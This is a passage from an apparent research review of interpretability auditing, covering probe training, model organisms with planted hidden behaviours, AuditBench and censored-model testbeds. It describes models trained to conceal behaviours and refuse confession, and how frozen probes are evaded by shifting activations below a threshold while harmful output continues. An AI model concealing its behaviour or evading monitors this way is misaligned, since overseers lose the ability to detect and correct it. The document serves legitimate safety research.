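| Words on the list | Head loss | w | Added next-word loss (nats) | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
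| 8 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Unbalanced | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

The control's AUC is well above 0.5, presumably because ordinary activations encode a passage's topic, and the topic makes some words more likely than others.

An extra 0.010 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 1%. The 95% confidence interval, from three pairs of runs, is −0.015 to +0.034 nats, so the true increase could be zero or more than three times the estimate. An extra 0.14–0.20 nats raises perplexity by 15–22%, which few developers would accept. Some increase is plausible, since the activation has only 768 entries to hold information about 512 words. But the 512-word runs also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the table doesn't show how much of the extra loss comes from the longer list.

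The method also worked at layer 9, where the AUC was 0.95–0.98 and the loss increased by about 0.01 nats. Replacing the linear head with a nonlinear one gave an AUC of 0.98–0.99 but increased the loss by about 0.09 nats. In the synthetic sandbox, the loss increased by only 0.001 nats, and fresh probes read the listed slots perfectly in all five runs. None of the supervised runs contained the private codes that had appeared in every ordinary sandbox run.

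All of this requires access to training, because a developer cannot add this readability to a finished model without changing its weights. The largest model Dingeto trained this way has 160 million parameters.

### No benefit for words outside the list

To test the scope of the effect, Dingeto replaced true words in a verbalizer's descriptions with words that were not in the text. Some replacements were random, and others were the ones that best preserved the description's reconstruction score, which makes them harder to detect with that score. A probe then had to score words that were in the text above these false replacements.

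| Words tested | False replacements | AUC, supervised model | AUC, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 64 listed words | Random | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| The 64 listed words | Chosen to keep the score high | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Words ranked 64–128, never listed | Random | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Words ranked 64–128, never listed | Chosen to keep the score high | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The supervised model has a large advantage on listed words, and the advantage grows when the replacements are harder to catch. It has no advantage on unlisted words, but supervision doesn't seem to have hurt results on them either, since the difference between 0.66 and 0.70 is small enough to be chance.

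Some evidence from the sandbox suggests that training listed content to stay readable can make unlisted content less readable. When Dingeto listed only some of the slots, the readability of the others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. That was one scenario with one random seed, and the effect did not recur on Pythia. An auditor of a supervised model should still measure a sample of unlisted content, since a model with limited room in its activations might drop unlisted items to make space for listed ones.

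### Readability fades when the heads are gone

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and later stages may not include the heads. Dingeto trained the supervised Pythia model further on web text, using only the next-word loss. Dingeto had divided the listed words into two groups by rank, and tested them with fresh probes at each checkpoint.

| Further training | AUC, first group | AUC, second group | Word eight tokens back named correctly |
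|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 0.992 | 99% |
| 250 steps without heads | 0.827 | 0.849 | 32% |
| 1,000 steps without heads | 0.806 | 0.823 | 18% |
| 2,000 steps without heads | 0.789 | 0.812 | 17% |
| 2,000 steps, heads on every tenth step | 0.849 | 0.900 | 89% |
| Control after 2,000 steps | 0.770 | 0.793 | 14% |

In the first group, the supervised model lost about 73% of its advantage over the control within 250 steps, and about 90% within 2,000. The first 250 steps cover about 16 million tokens, around 3% of the number used to train the model to keep the content readable. The decline was nearly identical on new text from the original source, so switching to a different kind of text did not cause it.

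Since the probes were new at every checkpoint, realigning an old probe would not have helped. Duan's fresh probes did recover nearly all of the lost performance, but they read broad properties that the models had learned to represent without heads. The difference may arise because predicting text depends on such properties but rarely requires a record of which words occurred 50 tokens ago. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differ in model size and type of fine-tuning.

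Using the heads on every tenth step kept 86% of the advantage in naming the word eight tokens back, which supports Dingeto's claim that this schedule preserves most of the readability. For the presence of listed words, the table implies that only 37% of the advantage remained in the first group and 55% in the second. Dingeto ran each condition once and did not measure how the occasional supervision affected next-word loss.

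Readability takes longer to restore than to lose. In the original training, the heads for naming words were still near chance after 400 steps. A developer who wants an auditable model at release would therefore do better to keep the heads throughout training than to add them at the end.

### Readable content that the model does not use

The loss rewards the model, through the heads, for storing content but not for using it. Dingeto checked this by patching, which means replacing part of an activation and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. The change was about 0.003, but Dingeto gives no units and does not describe the procedure, so the figure supports only the rough conclusion that the supervised content had very little effect.

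Dingeto also warns that a model could do its computation without using the part of the activation that the probe reads. A developer who wants to monitor the model's decisions would therefore have to show that the readable copy influences those decisions.

### The argument against training on a probe's verdict

Decodability supervision aims for correct predictions, whatever the content is. A developer may instead want to reduce something, such as toxic replies or lies, and use a probe's score as the penalty. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two well-known objections to this, from the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz calls it "the most forbidden technique". Their argument can be set out in five premises.

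1. Training favours any change to the weights that lowers the score, whether or not the developer wanted that change.
2. The score can fall because the model stops the behaviour, or because the behaviour continues with activations that the probe does not flag.
3. The training signal can alter the activations that the probe reads.
4. Altering the activations is sometimes easier than stopping the behaviour.
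5. Once the behaviour escapes this probe, it also escapes any replacement the auditor could fit.

If all five hold, the developer has lost the means of detecting the behaviour and may not have reduced it.

Byrnes accepts the argument for today's language models but points out that it depends heavily on the third premise. In his account of human compassion, a person's belief that a friend is suffering triggers a reward signal. That signal changes what the person wants but can't directly alter the belief, so the belief stays accurate. Language models don't separate wants from beliefs in this way, so a penalty on a probe's score can change the representation directly.

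He later added that even with the two systems separated, a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the probe would go unpunished and could become more common. The separation prevents training from directly creating a hidden plan, but training can still reinforce one that arises by chance.

The fifth premise matters most to an auditor. If it is false, fitting a new probe after training restores the audit.

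### The toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond less toxically to toxic online comments. Their probes read layer 20 activations averaged over the reply. The labels came from a separate text-based toxicity classifier.

One set of runs used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and either a probe or the text classifier picked the least and most toxic. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

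| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUC of newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, toxicity was easier to read after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model can learn which replies the probe scores better only if it preserves the features the probe uses.

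But this is a weak test of the argument, because the third premise doesn't apply. The probe scored the original model's replies only once, before training began, so nothing rewarded the model for changing its activations afterwards. The results are also noisy. Each toxicity rate comes from 100 replies in a single run, so the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be chance. With so few toxic replies, an AUC can also shift a lot by chance.

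Their other set of runs does meet the third premise. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with the loss

L = L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

where p_probe is the probability of toxicity given by a frozen probe. Here the penalty acts directly on the activations. The training probe's AUC was 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 in a run without the penalty, so the model may have partly evaded it. Newly fitted probes reached 0.973, compared with 0.958 without the penalty. With ten probes used in turn, the figures were 0.958 for the training probes and 0.957 for new ones.

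So the fifth premise failed here, though the penalty had little effect on the model's behaviour. It reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and multiplying λ by up to 1,000 brought no consistent improvement. The penalty may therefore have hardly changed the model's representations either.

### Probes that follow the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applied more pressure, using the probe's score as the only signal for safer behaviour. The researchers trained two models that readily answer harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with its refusals removed, and also trained Qwen3-14B to lie less. At each step the model wrote replies, the probes scored every token, and training pushed each score z below −1 using the penalty max(0, 1 + z). A second loss term kept the model close to its original behaviour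 on ordinary requests.

The researchers kept the probes frozen in some runs. In others, they refitted the probes after every step by running the same labelled texts through the updated model.

Frozen probes failed as the critics predict. The penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the replies stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless replies had moved in the same direction until the harmful ones crossed the probe's threshold.

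Suppose harmful replies score +2 on average and harmless ones −2, and the average harmful reply incurs a penalty of 3. If training shifts every activation so that all scores drop by 3, harmful replies average −1, harmless ones average −5, and the penalty is zero at both averages. The gap is still 4, so a new threshold at −3 separates the two groups as well as before. The old probe's AUC also stays the same, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. An operator who monitored only AUC would not notice that the deployed threshold had stopped catching the average harmful reply.

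Refitting the probe makes this kind of shift useless because the threshold moves too. Refitted probes substantially reduced harmful replies in both models. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with groups of linear probes.

During training, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction, so a frozen probe can end up orthogonal to a refitted one. The rotation doesn't necessarily measure how much the model reorganised the concept, because many quite different directions can separate the same two classes. Wehner and Fritz compared ten toxicity probes fitted on different samples for the same unchanged model, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

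The researchers then fitted new linear probes on the trained models.

| Model and property | AUC before training | After training with single linear probes | After training with groups of nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The AUCs were about as high after training with refitted probes as after training with frozen ones. This is the best evidence so far against the fifth premise. Refitting might have been expected to do more damage, since a simple shift in the model no longer evades the probe and a deeper change is needed.

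The figures in the table come from labelled texts in existing datasets. They show that the trained models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but a new probe might miss the harmful replies that a trained model still writes. The 0.99 for dishonesty applies to lies told on instruction. On MASK, probes fitted on such lies had an AUC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 after it.

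Training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. When Wehner and Fritz fitted new probes at every step instead of updating the old ones, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers. They leave open what stronger training would do. They also cite work by other researchers showing that a model can be trained so that probes lose the signal.

The trained models replaced harmful answers with odd replies and almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. Other replies, especially from Mistral, were garbled. A low probe score rules out some replies but doesn't specify a good one. In a similar recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers count this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but the probe may have detected only the word.

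### External truth or a score to lower

The two training methods can use the same equipment. Byrnes remarks that there is no sharp line between a probe attached to a model and an extra output head. The losses look alike too:

- decodability supervision: L_LM + w · L_head(h, y)
- penalty on a probe's verdict: L_LM + λ · p_probe(h)

The important difference is that only decodability supervision uses the right answer, y. The head has to give a high probability when the content is present and a low one when it is absent, so shifting every activation in one direction gains nothing. Because the penalty on a verdict doesn't use y, any activation with a low score satisfies it, whether or not the behaviour has changed.

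Training with an external answer can still fail, as it did with the always-absent shortcut. An auditor could detect that failure at once because fresh probes couldn't read the words. But when a model escapes a penalty, the probe's low score looks like success, so the developer needs a separate measure of behaviour to detect the failure.

Training with refitted probes falls between these methods. The penalty isn't computed against a correct answer, but the probes are refitted on texts with fixed labels. Once shifting its representations no longer helps, the model can lower its score by writing different replies or by representing the labelled harmful and harmless texts alike. Critics fear the second outcome, and the penalty does not discourage it. Adding a head that had to keep telling the labelled texts apart would discourage it, but neither Dingeto nor the researchers who refitted their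 probes tested that combination.

Decodability supervision also needs correct answers for every training text. A program can supply them for the words in a passage, but people or other models have to label texts for a property such as harmfulness. Developers usually have no correct answers for a model's hidden aims unless they planted those aims themselves.

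## Whether planted content stands in for real hidden content

Researchers who test auditing methods also lack correct answers about real hidden content, and most of them get around this by planting the content themselves, as with the secret words of the Taboo models. Success on planted content bears on real audits only through an inference:

1. The method finds content that researchers planted.
2. Planted content resembles the content that ordinary training would leave, in the respects the method relies on.
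3. So the method would also find content that ordinary training left.

An experiment on a testbed can establish the first statement but not the second. Planted content doesn't have to be about the same subject as real hidden content. A model that hides the word "gold" is harmless, but it is still a good test if the word affects the activations the way a real secret would. However, training a model on one narrow subject may make the secret unusually easy to find.

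If planted content is easier to find than real hidden content, a method's success on a testbed is weak evidence that the method will work in real audits. Failure is still informative, because a method that misses easy cases will probably miss hard ones too.

### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six gave bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six were Taboo models, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

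The researchers compared each organism with the original model in four steps.

1. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts.
2. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the result over all the texts.
3. They inserted this average difference into a separate prompt and listed the 20 tokens to which the model then gave the highest probability.
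4. They also added the difference to the organism's activations while it answered ordinary chat prompts, and read the replies.

At the most informative of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the tokens listed for these differences related to the subject of the fine-tuning. For the cat organism they included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". So fine-tuning on cake documents, for example, also affects how a model processes text that isn't about cakes.

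An AI agent then tried to identify the purpose of each organism's fine-tuning, and a language model graded its description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required roughly the right subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Evidence available to the agent | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
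| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty prompts to the models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. When every training document concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. To test this, they took the component of the organism's activation along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two, as one would expect if the bias towards the training topic was overfitting. The result on web text was unclear for the third, a Gemma model.

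Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The traces from narrow training still appeared when the researchers compared the organisms with models from before chat training, even though that difference also included the effects of chat training. The researchers conclude that the traces are artificially strong and that realistic training on varied data would leave weaker, more scattered ones. This seems right, although chat training is an imperfect comparison because it has no single subject to recognise.

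Whether such a trace helps a probe depends on what the probe compares. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. The probe's score becomes

w · (h + δ) + b = w · h + (b + w · δ)

Within one model, every text's score moves by the same amount, w · δ. A newly trained probe for whether a text mentions a minor gains nothing from this shift, because fitting the bias b offsets it. But a probe that has to tell "gold" models from "moon" models can succeed on any text if w · δ is +3 for one group and −3 for the other. Probes that identified concealed concepts across 20 fine-tuned models, even on unrelated prompts, may have benefited from such a difference.

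### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

If narrow training makes planted content too easy to find, other ways of planting the same content should give different results. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 organisms built from two models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They used four methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking, favouring Italian dishes when food comes up, and mentioning submarines when military matters come up.

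- Demonstrations: fine-tuning a finished model on conversations that show the behaviour.
- Documents: fine-tuning a finished model on invented texts, such as news articles and advertisements, that embed it.
- Preference pairs: applying direct preference optimisation (DPO) to a finished model.
- Integrated training: repeating the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data altered, as if that data had always favoured the behaviour.

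They used demonstrations, documents and preference pairs, both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, making seven versions of each behaviour. They also adjusted training so that every version showed the behaviour about equally often, because more frequent behaviours are easier to detect. The OLMo submarine models, for example, mentioned submarines in response to roughly 75–80% of military prompts.

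Finally, they trained 96 "student" models on replies written by the organisms or by models prompted to show the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. The table shows how often, on average, an investigator identified the behaviour from an activation oracle's answers.

| Model | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Organisms, all training methods | 41.1% |
| Organisms with integrated training | 10.8% |
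| Students of organisms trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of organisms trained on preference pairs after the fact | 6.0% |
| Students of organisms with integrated training | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for activation oracles and for steering, in which researchers add activation differences to a model and read its output. The exception was the logit lens, which revealed the Italian-food preference comparatively well in the integrated model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the student models are hard to read because they learned the behaviour from a model's ordinary replies, which lack the artificial style of the original training data.

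Apart from the low scores for integrated training, few patterns were consistent. The same training method could make one behaviour easy to find and another hard to find. The ranking of training methods also changed between interpretability techniques and, in some cases, between OLMo and Gemma.

The study doesn't establish why, but the source of the data is probably part of the reason. When the researchers planted the submarine behaviour again using synthetic data, it was generally harder to detect with the logit lens and steering, although the models mentioned submarines about as often. Among the integrated versions, the baking version used newly generated pairs, the food version used rewritten replies, and the main submarine version used examples from outside the original dataset. Differences between the behaviours could therefore partly reflect how their data was made.

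Chance differences between training runs seem to matter less. Changing the order of the training data barely affected the scores of the baking models. But the techniques mostly failed on those models, so the scores had little room to vary.

Planted behaviours that are harder to read are not necessarily more realistic. Integrated training imitates one way a model could pick up a behaviour during development, but nobody has measured whether real hidden behaviours are as hard to read as the ones it produces. A detection rate measured on model organisms from one training method may therefore not hold for the same behaviour planted another way.

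### AuditBench

Larger models with more worrying behaviours show the same dependence on training. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers made four models for each behaviour by planting it with either documents or demonstrations, then training the model not to confess in one of two ways.

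The training against confession was necessary because some organisms revealed their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on demonstrations. The weaker form of training against confession uses example replies that don't confess. The stronger form also penalises confessions, and it lowered the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

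An AI agent questioned each model, sometimes with one additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has another model write many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the chat format. It needs no access to activations.

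The effect of tools that do use activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Training that planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with chat only | Average effect of activation-based tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% | Rose to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | About 34% | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | – | Fell by 3.5 points |
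| Demonstrations | Stronger | – | Fell by 3.8 points |

A tool can make an audit worse by misleading the agent. For instance, steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its effort on those. The agent's overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

None of AuditBench's tools was a supervised probe. The activation-based ones were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. The *Lottery* experiments didn't include a supervised probe either. AuditBench's results therefore don't show whether probes would work on demonstration-trained models. Using a probe would also have required a candidate behaviour first, and finding one was the agent's main difficulty.

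Some of the individual results may overstate how well the tools work. On one document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But this model was among the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop and tune their tools. They also acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may make all their model organisms easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

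### Conflicting advice on building better organisms

The traces seem to come from training on a single subject, so an obvious remedy is to add other data. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the 40,000 documents they used for each set of false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. They advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the planted content.

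That condition can be hard to meet. In their smallest Llama model, the traces fell to the level of an ordinary model, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well, so the weaker trace may partly reflect a weaker belief. When Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, adding an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect on detection. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, detection fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The two studies used different techniques and behaviours, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

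Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, recommend against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make biased choices on medical questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young. They measured a different problem from Minder and colleagues, so the two groups' advice only appears to conflict.

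| | Minder and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixed in | Web text | Chat conversations |
| Main measure of harm or benefit | Whether activation differences reveal the planted subject | Whether the model's written reasoning differs from the original model's |
| Relevant tokens in the activation difference, without mixing | 20–80% | About 1% or less |
| Effect of mixing | Weaker traces, and in some models weaker belief in the planted facts | Less natural reasoning in all six comparisons |

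Wang and colleagues had a language model guess whether solutions to school mathematics problems came from an organism or from the original model. They converted its accuracy into a score:

naturalness = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

Guessing at chance gives a score of 1, and perfect identification gives 0. Mixing in chat data lowered the score by 0.028 to 0.157, so the judge's accuracy rose by roughly 1 to 8 percentage points. The organisms had picked up the style of the added conversations. After mixing with one dataset, 11.1% of their solutions used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

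The activations of these medical organisms contained almost no detectable trace before mixing, so the experiment could not show whether mixing removes one. Researchers who find a strong trace still have reason to try adding web text, but if they find none, they would gain little from adding chat data and may introduce a new artefact.

Wang and colleagues also recommend preference training over ordinary fine-tuning, because it preserved more of the original model's medical accuracy. Their last recommendation is to merge the organism's weights back towards the original model's:

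merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism's weights

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 it is the original model. For one organism with the age bias, the biased behaviour was as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the researchers' minimum at q = 0.6. Merging moved its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning back towards the original model's. Moderate merging can therefore undo some side effects while keeping the planted behaviour.

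Results were mixed on whether organisms with fewer side effects are harder to audit. Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. Higher medical accuracy correlated with more bias-revealing tokens in organisms with a racial bias (0.49), while better chat quality correlated with fewer such tokens in those with a gender bias (−0.40).

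Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the OLMo organisms from the *Lottery* experiments. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), though the researchers don't claim that the loss of knowledge caused the difference. An organism damaged in this way may make a method look worse than it is, whereas a strong trace can make it look better.

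They consider a model organism realistic if it stays close to the original model on general tasks. A model organism could meet this standard and still represent its planted bias differently from a model that learned the same bias from medical records.

### Censored models as a testbed

Researchers can also avoid artificial organisms by studying models that already withhold something. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used models from Chinese developers that censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these topics, the models often make false statements or refuse to answer, but they sometimes answer correctly, which is the evidence that they hold the information.

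The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, capping the number from each topic. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To establish the truth, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, a model that doesn't censor these topics, and split the answers into separate facts. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three answers and another model confirmed it. This gave more than 1,500 facts.

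The main tests used Qwen3-32B and a smaller relative, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three methods worked best at drawing out the facts:

- letting the model continue a plain text outside the chat format, in which an "unbiased AI" is about to answer
- putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the censored one
- fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty that have nothing to do with the censored topics

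Ten answers per question from the smaller model yielded 73% of the facts with honesty fine-tuning, compared with 26% without it. The model must already have held most of the additional facts, since the fine-tuning data didn't contain them. No method removed all the false answers.

These results allow a rough check on whether findings from planted secrets carry over to real hidden content. Having the model write the user's turn was the best method for two of the three kinds of planted secret in the benchmark by Cywiński and colleagues, but on both Qwen3 models it produced less honest answers than ordinary questioning. The smaller model tended to end the user's turn almost at once, and the larger one went on to write another censored answer. Having the model continue plain text worked well both on these models and in AuditBench. Sparse autoencoders revealed little that was not already visible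 in the prompt's wording.

Unlike AuditBench, this study included a supervised linear probe. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on 306 pairs of prompts built from unrelated factual statements. Both prompts in a pair contained the same statement, but one began with an instruction to give accurate information and the other with an instruction to give false information. They then used the probe to detect false answers about censored topics. On the smaller model, it did about as well as asking the censored model to judge its own answer, which came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. On Qwen3-32B, the probe did worse than this self-judging method.

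This is better evidence for probes than most results from model organisms, since no researcher planted the content and the probe's training data didn't mention the topics. But the researchers chose the layer, and one of ten wordings of the instructions, using datasets that included the ten tuning questions. They also left out partly true answers, which makes the task easier. And false answers on these topics may share official phrasing, so the probe could be responding partly to the wording, as probes for sandbagging did. A text classifier trained on the same pairs would not resolve this, because the statements in them are identical. Comparing true and false answers written in the same official style would be a better check.

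Censored knowledge also differs from other content that an auditor might look for.

- The truth is public, so an auditor knows what to ask and can check the answer. Nobody has a similar reference for a model's hidden aims.
- The developers deliberately trained the models to suppress these answers. A behaviour that emerged by accident might affect the activations differently.
- The selection favoured questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that it always refuses. Casademunt and colleagues expect that removing the model's refusal direction would uncover most of the content behind constant refusals.
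- Some of the 1,500 facts may be unknown to the smaller model. A missing fact is then ignorance, not concealment.

The testbed therefore supports conclusions about suppressed public facts much better than conclusions about secret goals.

### Limits of templated sandboxes

Templated sandboxes, such as the five-slot stories about Mia, are the furthest from real models. Some of their results hold despite this difference, such as the proof that a verbalizer and its reconstructor can develop private codes. But four features of the sandbox limit what we can infer from it about ordinary models, including how often private codes develop in them.

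The sandbox has a closed vocabulary, so every claim in its coverage figures has a matching probe. In ordinary text, the place could be named by any of thousands of words or by a description nobody had listed.

The sandbox also states each fact in a fixed form, such as "Mia is in a forest", so a probe never has to detect the same fact in "she lost the path among the pines". Checkervarty's probes for disobeyed instructions transferred poorly between different kinds of failure. A sandbox with only one wording for each fact cannot reveal poor transfer of that kind, and it probably understates how many labelled examples an auditor needs.

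The sandbox models are small. A larger model has more room to keep facts that it doesn't need for its next predictions, but it also has far more facts to fit into that room. It is hard to predict from the sandbox which effect would be stronger. Dingeto's experiments on Pythia-160M are a step towards ordinary text, though that model is still hundreds of times smaller than the one in AuditBench.

Finally, the results come from few random seeds. Private codes appeared in all five ordinary sandbox runs, but if the true rate were only 55%, five out of five would still occur about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). The coverage figures come from a single run. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would all use the same template.
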